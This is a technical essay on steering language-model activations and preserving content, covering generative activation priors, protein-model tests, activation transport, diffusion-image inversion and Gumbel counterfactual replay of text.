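A simplified example shows what the correction can and can't do. Suppose that ordinary activations, once standardized, follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution along each direction, with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Even after standardizing, $s$ can differ between directions because coordinates can be correlated. If two coordinates always rise and fall together, their sum varies a lot and their difference hardly at all.

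Now push an activation along one of these directions. Mixing in noise at level $t$ multiplies the push by $1-t$, and the noisy activations have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1-t)^2s^2+t^2}$. An ideal GLP then rescales them so that their standard deviation is $s$ again. The fraction of the push that remains is

$$k = \frac{s(1-t)}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2s^2+t^2}}$$

| Standard deviation $s$ | Noise level 0.3 | Noise level 0.5 | Noise level 0.7 |
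|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% |
| 1 | 92% | 71% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 10% | 4% |

At a noise level of 0.5, noise-and-denoise editing leaves a push almost unchanged if activations often vary along its direction, and nearly removes it if they rarely do.

Unlike lowering the steering strength, the correction shrinks some parts of a steering vector more than others. Suppose the vector has two equal parts, one along a direction with $s = 10$ and one along a direction with $s = 0.1$. Lowering the steering strength shrinks both equally, while the correction keeps the first and removes 90% of the second. This helps the user if the first part makes the reply warmer and the second only disrupts the later layers.

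But the GLP has no information about which part the user wanted. A behavior that is rare in web text could easily lie along a direction with small $s$, and the correction would then weaken it.

The repair keeps the same fraction of the original content. If an 84-dollar reply and a 48-dollar reply differ along a direction with $s = 1$, the repair keeps only 71% of the difference. It adds random variation to make up for the loss, since the results have to vary as much as ordinary activations do. In this example $k$ is also the correlation between the original value and the corrected one, so along a direction with $s = 0.1$ the result is close to a random draw. Plain steering leaves the difference between the two activations intact, so the repair can lose content that steering alone would have kept.

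Real activations aren't Gaussian, and a trained network can behave quite differently from this formula. In the Gaussian example, the correction removes the same fraction of every push along a given direction, whatever its size. A real GLP might instead move a very distant activation most of the way back, or turn it into an ordinary activation with a different meaning, just as denoising a noised image of a dog can produce a jaguar.

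### Three tests with steering

Luo and colleagues tested the correction on three kinds of steering vector. For each, they varied the steering strength with and without the GLP, and a language model scored how strongly the text showed the concept and how fluent it was.

In the first test, they picked 500 random features from a sparse autoencoder for Llama 8B and steered the model with each feature's direction. The model continued five instructions per feature. In the second test, they steered the instruction-tuned version of Llama 8B to be evil, to flatter the user or to make things up. They used persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, and collected 200 answers per trait. The GLP had learned from the base model but still worked on the instruction-tuned one.

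In both tests, the correction gave higher concept scores at the same fluency, so the user can steer harder before the text loses fluency. In one pair of answers steered toward evil, the answer at strength 3.0 with the correction was as fluent as the one at 2.0 without it. If the correction had only weakened the vector, the concept scores at equal fluency should have stayed about the same.

The improvement also helps explain why strong steering does damage, which the steering-strength curves left open. Steering might dilute the original activation, or it might produce activations that later layers process incorrectly. The GLP has no access to the original activation, so it can't restore diluted content and can only make the steered activation more typical. Since that alone improves fluency, part of the damage probably comes from off-distribution activations.

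The third test used positive sentiment. Llama 1B had to continue 100 neutral openings, such as "as a young child," and the vector was the usual difference of two averages. Luo and colleagues also ran a larger version with 1,000 openings on Llama 8B, for both positive and negative sentiment. In that version, they measured fluency by the probability the model itself assigned to the text. Repetitive text can score well on this measure, and the uncorrected text was often repetitive. One continuation repeated "I was a very good student" until it reached the length limit. The corrected text still scored better, which makes the result more convincing.

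The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. At about that strength, Aparin and Gaintseva found that steering did enormous damage without improving the target behavior any further. A user who cares about content would therefore avoid such strengths if a weaker vector worked, but Luo and colleagues found that their vectors often needed them.

Larger GLPs give better repairs. Luo and colleagues trained four of them on Llama 1B, with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, and fitted the training loss $L$ to the amount of computing $C$, measured in arithmetic operations:

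$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\,C^{-0.169}$$

On this curve, the loss approaches a floor of 0.52, and using 60 times as much compute halves the remaining distance. The average of the concept and fluency scores improved as the loss fell. A better GLP might also preserve more content, but this test doesn't score content preservation.

### Does the content survive?

Luo and colleagues write that the correction preserves the semantic content of a steered activation, but the three tests measure only the concept that the steering vector added. They don't measure the rest of that content, which is whatever the text was about before steering.

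In the first and third tests, Luo and colleagues used AxBench's concept and fluency scores but left out its third score, relevance to the instruction, which is the closest of the three to measuring content retention. They also didn't report results on MMLU or any other test of correct answers for steered models.

The best evidence that content survives comes from a test without steering. Luo and colleagues added noise at level 0.5 to ordinary activations from Llama 8B, removed it with the GLP and put the results back into the model. They then measured how much worse the model predicted real text, and compared this with the same measurement for activations reconstructed by a sparse autoencoder.

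| Model | Increase in loss, GLP | Increase in loss, sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base | 0.051 | 0.198 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.086 | 0.222 |

An increase of 0.051 raises perplexity by about 5%, and 0.198 raises it by about 22%. A 5% increase is small for activations that were half noise, so in the Gaussian example's terms, most of what the model needs to predict the next token must lie along directions with large $s$.

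But the loss is an average over all tokens, and a refund amount is only one of them. If the correction reduces the probability of the right token from 90% to 1% at one place in every hundred and changes nothing elsewhere, the average loss rises by $\ln(90)/100$, or about 0.045. So a result of 0.051 could mean slight, mostly harmless damage everywhere or serious damage to one number or name in every hundred tokens.

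The GLP is also poorly suited to restoring a lost number, because it processes each activation separately. If noise hides the amount in the activation for "84", the GLP can't use the other words in the reply to recover it, whereas an image model can repair one part of a dog using the rest of the dog. Later layers of the language model can still compare tokens, but by then all the activations have been noised and denoised.

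Some of the printed examples show that a response can fit the concept without doing the task. One prompt asks the model to solve $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$, whose only real solution is 4. The steering feature represents proper nouns and significant dates. Without the correction, the model wrote a long list of lettered answer options and chose none. With it, the model wrote a story about a "supercomputer equation" from 1983, which fits the feature much better but doesn't solve the equation.

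In another example, a traveler asks what to do in Okinawa, and the feature represents changes in data or statistics. Without the correction, the model's answer recommended a sight but described it confusingly. With the correction, the answer discussed temperature differences and included a request for recommendations. On the project page for *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, the model produces no code when asked for a C++ program, with or without the correction.

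These examples aren't a fair sample of what the correction does to content, because they come from strong steering of a base model that wasn't trained to follow instructions and might have failed some of the tasks anyway. But they show that a text can improve on both test scores and still ignore what the user asked for. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* says in its plain-language summary for ICML that the GLP can steer "without the usual tradeoff in writing quality". The paper's results support a weaker claim, since fluency still falls as steering gets stronger, though it starts falling at a higher strength.

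The most useful experiment for comparison with images would vary the noise level, as Meng and colleagues did with SDEdit. Luo and colleagues explain that more noise gives the GLP more freedom to change the activation, while less noise preserves more of it, but they report steering results only at a noise level of 0.5. They did compare noise levels for a different task, detecting concepts in activations with the GLP. So no results yet show how much content a given noise level preserves in a steered model, or whether 0.5 is a good choice.

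The best noise level probably depends on the steering strength. Mild steering leaves little to repair, and the correction raises perplexity by about 5%, so a low level seems sensible. The same amount of noise masks a very long steering vector less, so strong steering may need a higher level, as an all-white picture does in SDEdit.

Luo and colleagues name three limitations of the GLP: it treats tokens independently, mostly works at a single layer, and receives only the noisy version of the activation. They suggest that also giving it the clean activation could reduce the loss of information. In *UniSteer*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a related flow model that takes a description of the wanted behavior as input, but they didn't compare it with the GLP.

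### An independent test on proteins

The most direct test by other researchers uses a protein language model. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Hinjos and Urcelay (2026) trained GLPs on activations from ESM-2, which reads a protein as a string of amino acids and fills in masked ones. The version they steered has only eight million parameters.

The goal was to make proteins more or less hydrophobic (water-repelling), charged or unstable. In each of 30 rounds, the software masked 10% of the amino acids, added a steering vector at the masked positions and let the model fill them in. Half of the runs included a correction at a noise level of 0.7. By the end, the model had rewritten about 96% of a typical protein at least once.

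The correction made single activations less unusual, as intended. Hinjos and Urcelay measured how unusual an activation was by the GLP's loss, which rose from 0.87 without steering to 1.74 at the highest steering strength. One correction brought it back to 0.94. This measure favors the correction because the same network produced the corrected activations.

The gain disappeared in the finished proteins. When ESM-2 processed them again, the activations from the corrected runs were no more typical than those from the uncorrected runs. The model has to turn each activation into one of 20 amino acids, and the next round starts from those amino acids. The Llama models may lose less in this conversion, because a language model that generates text from left to right usually stores its later layers' results for earlier tokens and reuses them.

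The correction also made steering much more effective, which is surprising given the Gaussian example. At a moderate steering strength, proteins steered up and down differed in hydrophobicity by 1.58 with the correction and by only 0.08 without it. Masking may partly explain this. The GLP learned from activations of visible amino acids, so it may turn the vague activation at a masked position into one that represents a specific amino acid, and the steering vector then influences which one.

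Hinjos and Urcelay also ran the correction with the steering strength set to 0, which shows what it does by itself:

| Starting proteins | Change in hydrophobicity, no correction | Change in hydrophobicity, correction |
|---|---|---|
| Water-attracting | +0.35 | +1.15 |
| Water-repelling | −0.28 | +0.54 |

Without the correction, both groups moved toward the middle. The correction added about 0.8 to both, or 1.8 times the standard deviation among natural proteins. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute this increase to a pull toward whatever is typical under the GLP. A second experiment, which set features of a sparse autoencoder to fixed values and used a noise level of 0.5, had a similar result. With no feature changed, the correction raised the share of the protein in helices from 54% to 77%.

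The correction also weakened some wanted changes. When the researchers pushed hardest for strands, another common shape, it cut the share of strands from 11% to 6%.

A GLP trained on web text could pull a refund reply toward common phrasing in the same way. That would be harmless if it changed only the wording, but it could also replace an unusual amount or condition with a more common one. A test on text should therefore include a run with the correction and no steering.

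For a protein, the closest thing to content retention is whether it still folds into a stable shape. Hinjos and Urcelay measured this with a structure predictor's confidence score, which runs from 0 to 1. Average confidence ranged from 0.37 to 0.65 across the six groups of starting proteins and fell to between 0.23 and 0.32 after the 30 rounds, even without steering or correction. Adding steering or correction changed it little. The drop came from how much the model rewrote, since proteins with up to 15% of their amino acids replaced folded about as well as before. The correction improved control over the chosen property but didn't protect the rest of the protein.

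### Activations that no prompt can produce

Luo and colleagues call the correction "on-manifold" steering, meaning that it returns activations to the region where ordinary ones lie. A stricter standard would require that some prompt could have produced the activation. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steered activations almost surely fail this standard. "Non-surjective" means that the map from prompts to activations does not reach every possible activation.

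Every small region of activation space contains uncountably many points, but there are only countably many prompts. Mishra and colleagues show that if a model's initial weights are random and its layers use a certain kind of smooth function, the distance between a steered activation and the activation from another prompt is the same kind of function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only for a set of weight values with probability 0. Finding one choice of weights that gives a nonzero distance rules out the possibility that it is zero everywhere.

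They extend this to trained models and to steering vectors computed as the difference of two averages. Even if someone designs a vector so that the activation at one token exactly matches an activation from another prompt, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

The theorem doesn't establish how far a steered activation is from the nearest ordinary one. A number chosen at random between 0 and 1 almost surely has more than three decimal places, yet it is always within 0.0005 of a number that has only three. Similarly, a steered activation could match no prompt's activation exactly but be close enough to one that the difference doesn't matter. The GLP doesn't help by the standard of an exact match either, because its output depends on continuous random noise and so almost surely matches no prompt's activation. The theorem therefore can't show that steering does damage or that a correction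 undoes it. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to later work.

Their experiments do measure distances. For three chat models with about half a billion to one billion parameters, they searched the whole vocabulary for the token whose activation matched a given one. With ordinary activations, this search recovered the whole prompt. With steered ones, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt, and the closest match was far from the steered activation.

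In most cases, the closest tokens spelled out the original prompt exactly, and even strong steering didn't make other tokens a better match. So a steered activation still contains enough information to identify the words it came from. This supports the idea that plain steering hides content from the later layers without destroying it. Noise at a level of 0.5 could destroy some of that content. Running the same search on corrected activations would be a simple way to check.

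### Moving activations without adding noise

Steering can also keep activations ordinary without adding noise. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) describes Activation Transport, a method from Apple that works on both language and image models. It changes the activations for one kind of text, such as toxic text, so they are distributed like those for another kind.

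The method treats each number in the activation separately. It collects the number's values on a few hundred toxic sentences and on equally many harmless ones, sorts both lists and pairs the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. It then fits a straight line, $\omega a + \beta$, that turns the toxic values $a$ into the harmless ones as accurately as possible. The user chooses a strength $\lambda$ from 0 to 1:

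$$T(a,\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda(\omega a + \beta)$$

Ordinary steering with a difference of averages is the special case in which $\omega = 1$, so it shifts the average without changing the spread. Suppose an activation averages 2 on toxic text with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 on harmless text with a standard deviation of 0.5. A toxic value of 4 is two standard deviations above the toxic average. Subtracting 2, the difference between the averages, gives 2, which is four standard deviations above the harmless average. The fitted line, with $\omega = 0.5$ and $\beta = -1$, maps 4 to 1, which is two standard deviations above the harmless average.

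The fitted line destroys no information as long as $\omega$ isn't 0, because anyone who knows the line can reverse it. It also adds no computation at run time, since the software can build it into the model's weights in advance. But it ignores how the numbers vary together, so each number can look ordinary while the combination is one that the model never produces. A GLP can detect this kind of fault.

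Rodríguez and colleagues tested it on toxicity and on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with tempting false answers. They also measured MMLU accuracy, which Luo and colleagues didn't. "Shift only" applies the method with $\omega = 1$.

| Model and method | Toxic continuations | Correct on TruthfulQA | MMLU, with toxicity steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, no steering | 4.2% | 21.1% | 53.1% |
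| Gemma-2-2B, shift only | 0.5% | 25.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, fitted line | 0.6% | 26.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, no steering | 5.8% | 25.5% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, shift only | 1.4% | 32.9% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, fitted line | 1.4% | 33.2% | 64.5% |

Toxicity drops a lot, while knowledge falls by at most 1.8 percentage points. But the fitted line is barely better than the shift, and slightly worse on MMLU, so matching the spread of each number doesn't explain why so much knowledge survives. As in the work of Goyal and Daumé, the choice of behavior may matter more.

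The clearest advantage of the fitted line is that the same strength setting works across tasks and models. A value of 1 worked best for toxicity, for truthfulness and for bringing up a chosen concept, as well as on two image models, SDXL and FLUX. With the shift alone, the best strength for bringing up a concept was about 2.5. A rival method that adds a fixed vector needed strengths between 1 and 8, depending on the model and task. On the fitted line, 1 always means that the activations have moved all the way to the target distribution, while the meaning of a noise level or an ordinary steering strength varies between models.

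A setting that transfers may still lose a different amount of content. On SDXL, full strength raised the share of pictures that a classifier recognized as the wanted style from about 12% to 95%. The pictures kept about 80% of their CLIP similarity to the original caption. The caption doesn't mention the style, so part of the drop in similarity may come from the intended style change.

Nobody has compared the GLP and Activation Transport on the same steering task with a test of correct answers. Yang and colleagues have a suitable benchmark, but neither method is among the 23 they tested. The most similar method they tested is Spherical Steering, which rotates an activation toward the target and preserves one property of an ordinary activation, its length. It didn't outperform prompting without extra damage either.

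## Can the original be recovered exactly and then edited?

Noise-and-denoise editing destroys part of the original, and the model has to generate a replacement. Inversion tries to avoid that loss by finding the noise that the model would turn back into the original if given the old prompt. It then runs the model from that noise with a new prompt.

Both images and text can be recovered exactly, but this doesn't ensure that the content survives an edit, because exact recovery only shows what the unaltered model does with the unaltered prompt. Text is also more fragile than a picture, since one changed token can alter everything after it.

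### Running an image generator backwards

The standard generation process adds fresh random noise at every step, so the same starting noise can lead to many pictures. DDIM, a generation method from 2020, makes each step a fixed calculation with no added noise. A given starting noise therefore always leads to the same picture, and in principle the software can run the calculation in reverse.

As before, a noisy picture is $x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t z$. Let $\epsilon(x_t, t)$ be the network's guess at the noise. Subtracting the guess gives an estimate of the clean picture:

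$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\epsilon(x_t,t)}{a_t}$$

DDIM then mixes this estimate with the same guessed noise at the next lower level, so $x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\hat{x}_0 + b_{t-1}\,\epsilon(x_t,t)$. The formula becomes simpler if we divide each picture by its $a_t$. With $u_t = x_t/a_t$ and $r_t = b_t/a_t$, one step is

$$u_{t-1} = u_t - (r_t - r_{t-1})\,\epsilon(x_t,t)$$

To go the other way, the software has to add back what this step subtracted:

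$$u_t = u_{t-1} + (r_t - r_{t-1})\,\epsilon(x_t,t)$$

But the right-hand side contains $x_t$, the picture the software is trying to find. DDIM inversion uses $\epsilon(x_{t-1},t)$ instead, assuming that consecutive pictures are almost the same. *SimInversion* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the resulting error in the guess is at most proportional to the distance between the two pictures, as long as the network's output doesn't change too abruptly.

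A picture with only one number shows how the error builds up. Suppose the number comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise doesn't shrink the original, so $a_t = 1$. The ideal guess at the noise is then $b_t x/(1+b_t^2)$, which is $2x/5$ at $b_t = 2$. Inverting a value of 1 from $b_t = 1$ to $b_t = 2$ in one step adds 2/5 of 1, which gives 1.4. Denoising back to $b_t = 1$ subtracts 2/5 of 1.4, or 0.56, which gives 0.84 instead of 1.

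Taking two half-sized steps reduces the loss from 16% to 9%, and taking four steps reduces it to 5%. Smaller steps help, but every step starts from a picture that is already slightly wrong. *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli, 2023) states that DDIM inversion becomes accurate only with many steps, such as 1,000. Editors typically use about 50.

### Why guidance magnifies the error

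Text prompts add a larger error. With a guidance scale of $w$, the network's guess is

$$\epsilon_w = w\,\epsilon(x_t,t,\text{prompt}) + (1-w)\,\epsilon(x_t,t,\text{no prompt})$$

Editors usually invert a photo with $w = 1$, where the second term disappears, but generate the edited version with a much higher value, often 7.5. Each denoising step then differs from the matching inversion step by 6.5 times the difference between the guesses with and without the prompt. Using more steps doesn't remove this error. With four times as many steps, each step is a quarter of the size, so the total error stays about the same.

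Inverting with a guidance scale of 7.5 as well makes the two directions match, but in practice a high scale also enlarges the approximation error. Qian and colleagues prove that any guidance scale would give perfect recovery if both directions used the same one and inversion solved the equation for $u_t$ exactly. Let $c$ be the change in the network's prediction between $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ with the prompt, and $n$ the change without it. At guidance scale $w$, the error is the length of $wc + (1-w)n$.

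If $c$ and $n$ both have length 1 and are at right angles, the error is 9.9 at a scale of 7.5, 1 at a scale of 1 and only 0.71 at a scale of 0.5. If $c$ and $n$ are identical, the error is 1 at every scale. The real values presumably lie between these cases, since the same network makes both guesses from the same picture. The general formula for the best scale, according to Qian and colleagues, is

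$$w^* = \frac{(n-c)^\top n}{\|c-n\|^2}$$

### Keeping the way back on course

Most editing methods of this kind run the model twice from the recovered noise. One run, the source branch, uses a description of the original photo and should reproduce it. The other, the target branch, uses the new prompt. At each step, the method copies information from the source branch to the target branch. Prompt-to-Prompt, a common choice, copies attention maps, which record how strongly each prompt word affects each part of the picture. If the source branch has drifted from the photo, the copied layout won't match the photo either.

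Null-text inversion corrects the drift by changing the vector that stands for "no prompt". At every step, it optimizes this vector until the denoising path returns close to the path recorded during inversion. *Direct Inversion* (Ju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes 148 seconds per image. It also notes that the network never received such vectors in training, which could make its output worse. Strongly steered language models have a similar problem, because steering pushes their activations outside the distribution they had in training.

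Direct Inversion needs no optimization. It stores every picture $x_t^*$ on the inversion path. When the source branch arrives at a different picture $x_t''$, the method adds the difference $x_t^* - x_t''$ to return the branch to the path. The source branch therefore ends exactly at the original, and the target branch runs as usual.

SimInversion changes only the guidance scale. It keeps 7.5 for the target branch but uses a lower scale for the source branch, during both inversion and denoising.

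Ju and colleagues also built a test called PIE-Bench. It has 700 images and ten kinds of edit, such as changing an object, a color or a style. For each image, there is one prompt that describes the original, another that describes the desired result, and a hand-drawn mask of the region that should change. Qian and colleagues compared the methods on it, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps and Prompt-to-Prompt:

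| Method | Match with prompt (higher is better) | Change in structure, thousandths (lower is better) | Background error, ten-thousandths (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion | 25.01 | 69.4 | 219.9 |
| Null-text inversion | 24.75 | 13.4 | 35.9 |
| Direct Inversion | 25.02 | 11.7 | 32.9 |
| SimInversion, source scale 0.5 | 25.18 | 15.8 | 40.9 |
| SimInversion, source scale 1 | 25.20 | 16.1 | 43.1 |

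The repairs reduce the background error, which is the average squared pixel difference outside the mask, by a factor of five to seven. The match with the prompt hardly changes, though within the edited region it falls slightly, from 22.4 to between 21.9 and 22.2. Plain DDIM inversion was therefore losing most of this content to numerical error and gaining very little edit strength. Lowering the noise level in SDEdit also protects the original, but it weakens the edit.

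Direct Inversion preserves the original image best, while SimInversion matches the prompt slightly better. The best source scale seems to vary from image to image. Picking the better of scales 0 and 1 for each image raised the prompt match to 25.67 and lowered the structural change to 14.8, but a user would have to make both versions and compare them.

Some background error remains even when the source branch is exact. Part of it may come from Stable Diffusion's image compression, which loses some detail before editing starts. The target branch also runs with a different prompt, so an exact source branch doesn't control everything in it.

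A method from June 2026 tries to correct the target branch directly. Lu, Guo and Guo (2026), in *Consistent-Inversion*, start from the idea that a good edit should be approximately reversible. At a few early steps, their software does the following:

1. Take the partly denoised picture from the target branch and invert it back to full noise, using the new prompt.
2. Denoise the result to the same step as before, using the description of the original.
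3. Subtract this picture from the one stored at that step when the software inverted the original photo.
4. Add a fraction of the difference, 0.5 by default, to the target branch.

The correction comes early because the first denoising steps largely determine the layout. On PIE-Bench with Stable Diffusion 3.5, Lu and colleagues report that it preserves backgrounds and structure better without weakening the match to the prompt. But the correction pulls the target branch toward the original even in parts the user wants to change, so they advise caution with edits that change the viewpoint, the number of objects or the arrangement of the whole scene.

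### Even the true noise doesn't preserve the picture

All these methods try to get closer to the noise that would have produced the photo. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues tested whether that is the right goal. They used pictures that a diffusion model had generated, so they knew the true noise. When they kept that noise and changed the prompt, the structure of the picture changed too. Shifting the noise sideways by a few pixels destroyed the picture's structure instead of moving the picture.

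They used the standard process, known as DDPM:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu(x_t) + \sigma_t z_t$$

Here $\mu(x_t)$ is the network's contribution, $z_t$ is the fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. Suppose that a second run uses the same $z_t$ but a new prompt, which changes $\mu$ to $\mu'$ and the pictures to $x_t'$. Subtracting one run from the other gives

$$x_{t-1}' - x_{t-1} = \mu'(x_t') - \mu(x_t)$$

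The noise cancels out, so none of the difference between the two pictures comes from chance. But after one step the network receives a different picture as well as a different prompt, and the formula doesn't limit how large the difference can grow. Holding the true noise fixed therefore guarantees the original picture only if the prompt also stays fixed.

The same equation shows how to invert any photo exactly. Choose any series of pictures $x_1, \dots, x_T$ to go with the photo $x_0$, and solve for the noise:

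$$z_t = \frac{x_{t-1} - \mu(x_t)}{\sigma_t}$$

Running the model with this noise reproduces the photo to machine precision, whichever series the user chose. There are infinitely many exact inversions, and they can behave very differently once the prompt changes, so perfect reconstruction doesn't indicate which ones are good for editing.

An earlier method, CycleDiffusion, chose the series so that the noise would resemble the noise of a normal run. The edited pictures lost their structure, much as they did with the true noise. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues instead make each $x_t$ by adding new, independent noise to the original photo. Consecutive pictures in a normal run share most of their noise, but these share none, so they are further apart and each $z_t$ has to be larger.

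If the network's predictions were perfect, the variance of $z_t$ would be $2b_{t-1}^2/\sigma_t^2 - 1$ instead of 1. With $b_{t-1} = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.2$, that is 31. Consecutive noise vectors also tend to point in opposite directions, because each one partly undoes the one before. This noise is therefore quite unlike the noise in a normal run, but it is much better for editing. In the printed examples, a black car turns red and a cat with a bow becomes a dog with a bow, and the layout stays the same. Shifting the noise also shifts the picture with little damage.

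Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues attribute this to larger noise carrying a stronger imprint of the picture. They may be right, but the noise's size alone isn't enough evidence, because with a perfect network all the extra variance would be random and unrelated to the picture. The imprint has to come from details the network fails to guess, which $z_t$ must then supply.

### Recovering the chance behind a text

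A language model also makes random choices, one for each token. To rerun it with the same randomness, the software must separate that randomness from the model's calculation, which it can do with the Gumbel-max trick. The model computes a number, called a logit, for each candidate token, and a token's probability is proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$. The software adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and chooses the token with the highest total. This gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling.

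Suppose that three tokens can follow "We will" in the refund reply. Their logits are 2, 1 and 0, which means probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Steering toward warmth then raises the logit of "gladly":

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Total after raising "gladly" by 0.5 | Total after raising "gladly" by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 2 | 0.6 | **2.6** | **2.6** | 2.6 |
| gladly | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | **2.7** |
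| soon | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An increase of 0.5 changes nothing in the text, even though it makes "gladly" more probable. An increase of 0.8 flips the token.

Replaying the noise makes it much easier to see what an intervention did. With new noise, two runs of the *same* model would choose different tokens here 49% of the time. Raising the logit of "gladly" by 0.8 increases that to only 55%, so nearly all the changes would be due to chance. With replayed noise, only 17% of the choices change, and the steering causes all of those changes.

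Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, apply this to texts whose noise nobody recorded. Their question is what a particular text would have been if an altered model had written it with the same luck. For each token of the text, they infer noise that would have led the original model to choose it:

1. Draw a total for the observed token from a Gumbel distribution centered on the logarithm of the sum of all the $e^{\text{logit}}$. In the example, this is $\ln(e^2 + e^1 + e^0)$, or about 2.4.
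2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution centered on its own logit, cut off so that it can't exceed the observed token's total.
3. Subtract the logits from the totals. The remainder is the noise.

Running the original model with this noise reproduces the text token for token. As with DDPM, many different noise values would reproduce the same text. Each draw of the noise is one way the text could have been sampled, and an altered model can produce a different counterfactual from each.

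The answer also depends on using the Gumbel method. Another way to sample is to lay the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and pick a random point. If the order is "gladly", "refund", "soon", the point 0.92 falls on "soon". Raising the logit of "gladly" by 0.8 lengthens its segment and shifts the others along, so the same point now falls on "refund". The token has changed from "soon" to "refund" only because "gladly" became more likely. The Gumbel method prevents such switches, since a new token can replace the old one only if its probability has risen relative to the old one's. This makes the method a sensible choice, but Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other methods share this property and can give different counterfactuals.

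Suppose the original token has probability $p$ before the change and $q$ after it. If no other token's probability has shrunk by a larger factor, the original token survives the replay with probability $q/p$. In the example, "refund" goes from 66.5% to 51.2%, so it survives 77% of the time. The same rule applies to rare tokens, so replay doesn't give unusual details any special protection. If the model gave "84" a probability of only 0.1% and steering halves it, the refund amount is lost half the time.

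### What replay shows about side effects

Ravfogel and colleagues used replay to test how precise common interventions are. They took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let a model continue each for up to 25 tokens. Then they altered the model and replayed the noise. Two alterations used MEMIT, a method that edits a fact by changing a small part of a model's weights. Both were made to GPT2-XL, an old model. One changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, and the other changed the home of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. The other alterations were steering toward truthfulness, steering from male to female, and instruction tuning, mostly with Llama 3 8B.

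Almost no Wikipedia sentences are about the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit should leave nearly all the texts unchanged. The paper prints five random pairs for each altered model. In eight of the ten pairs for the knowledge edits, the texts are identical. In one of the other two, the edit that placed koalas in New Zealand also changed a moth's location from Mexico to Switzerland. Steering and instruction tuning changed all 20 of their printed texts. For example, steering Llama from male to female changed the same moth's location from Sri Lanka to New Guinea.

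An earlier version of the paper measured how much of the original text the replayed text matched before the first difference. The median was around 50% for the knowledge edits and around 30% for steering, and the average for instruction tuning was around 24%. The embeddings of the original and replayed texts had a similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 for the knowledge edits and about 0.87 for the other alterations. These figures probably overstate the side effects, because that version inferred the noise by a rule that assigned too little of it to the observed token, which made the token too easy to replace, especially if it was unlikely. The ranking of the methods still agrees with the printed samples.

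The same version describes a test with 500 biographies of men. The model continued each one, and the researchers then replayed the noise while steering the model toward female. Only 52% of the new versions used female pronouns throughout, and 17% mixed male and female ones. The steering also changed people's jobs. In one example, an assistant professor who taught marketing, entrepreneurship and management became one who taught early childhood education and child development.

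The user loses the content whatever the cause. The steering method may have caused the loss directly, because the researchers fitted it to unpaired biographies of men and women, who differ in more than gender. Or the method may have changed only the pronoun, and the model's own associations with "she" then led it to change other details.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the Louvre edit on 75 sentences it was meant to change, in which the original GPT2-XL placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals named Rome and 45.4% still named Paris. The intended change was one word, but in one example the date and the founder changed too. In the original sentence, Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in Paris in 1308, while in the counterfactual a pope named Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108.

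### Why text is harder to hold in place

In both fields, exact recovery works only when nothing changes, because a change at one step affects the input to the next. A diffusion model can still revise the whole picture at later steps, but an ordinary language model can't change a token it has already produced. Once "Paris" has become "Rome", the model is likely to choose a founder and a date that fit Rome.

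Even a small chance of changing each token adds up quickly in longer texts. If an altered model changes each token with a probability of 3%, a 25-token text has a 47% chance of remaining identical, and a 100-token text has only a 5% chance. Ravfogel and colleagues stopped at 25 tokens, so a full page would probably have diverged more often.

Inserting a word causes a further problem, because the inferred noise is tied to positions in the text. Suppose steering turns "We will refund 84 dollars" into "We will gladly refund", so that the amount has to come fifth instead of fourth. The noise that favored "84" is in fourth place, where the model has already used it to choose "refund". The noise in fifth place came from "dollars" and contains no information about the amount. If the model would write "84" in 10% of replies without the matching noise, the amount is now preserved only about 10% of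 the time, even though the steering just added an adverb.

Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues saw a similar effect when they shifted the true noise of a picture by a few pixels. In both cases, the noise determines the content only if it stays in its original place. Image edits rarely need to move the whole picture, but making a sentence warmer often adds a word, which moves the words after it.

If the prompt states the amount, the problem largely disappears, because the model then gives "84" a probability close to 1 and almost any noise produces it. But then the prompt is preserving the amount, and the recovered noise contributes little.

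### Replay as an editing tool

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, use replay to edit text for schools. A teacher might want to show a student a better version of the student's own summary, with as much of the original wording as possible. The software infers the noise behind the summary, changes the score that the prompt asks for and runs the model again. It chooses the token with the highest value of

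$$\text{logit} + \beta \cdot \text{noise}$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives ordinary replay. At $\beta = 0$ the noise has no effect, so the model always writes its most probable token. The user can adjust $\beta$ to trade similarity to the original against the requested change, much as they would adjust the noise level for images.

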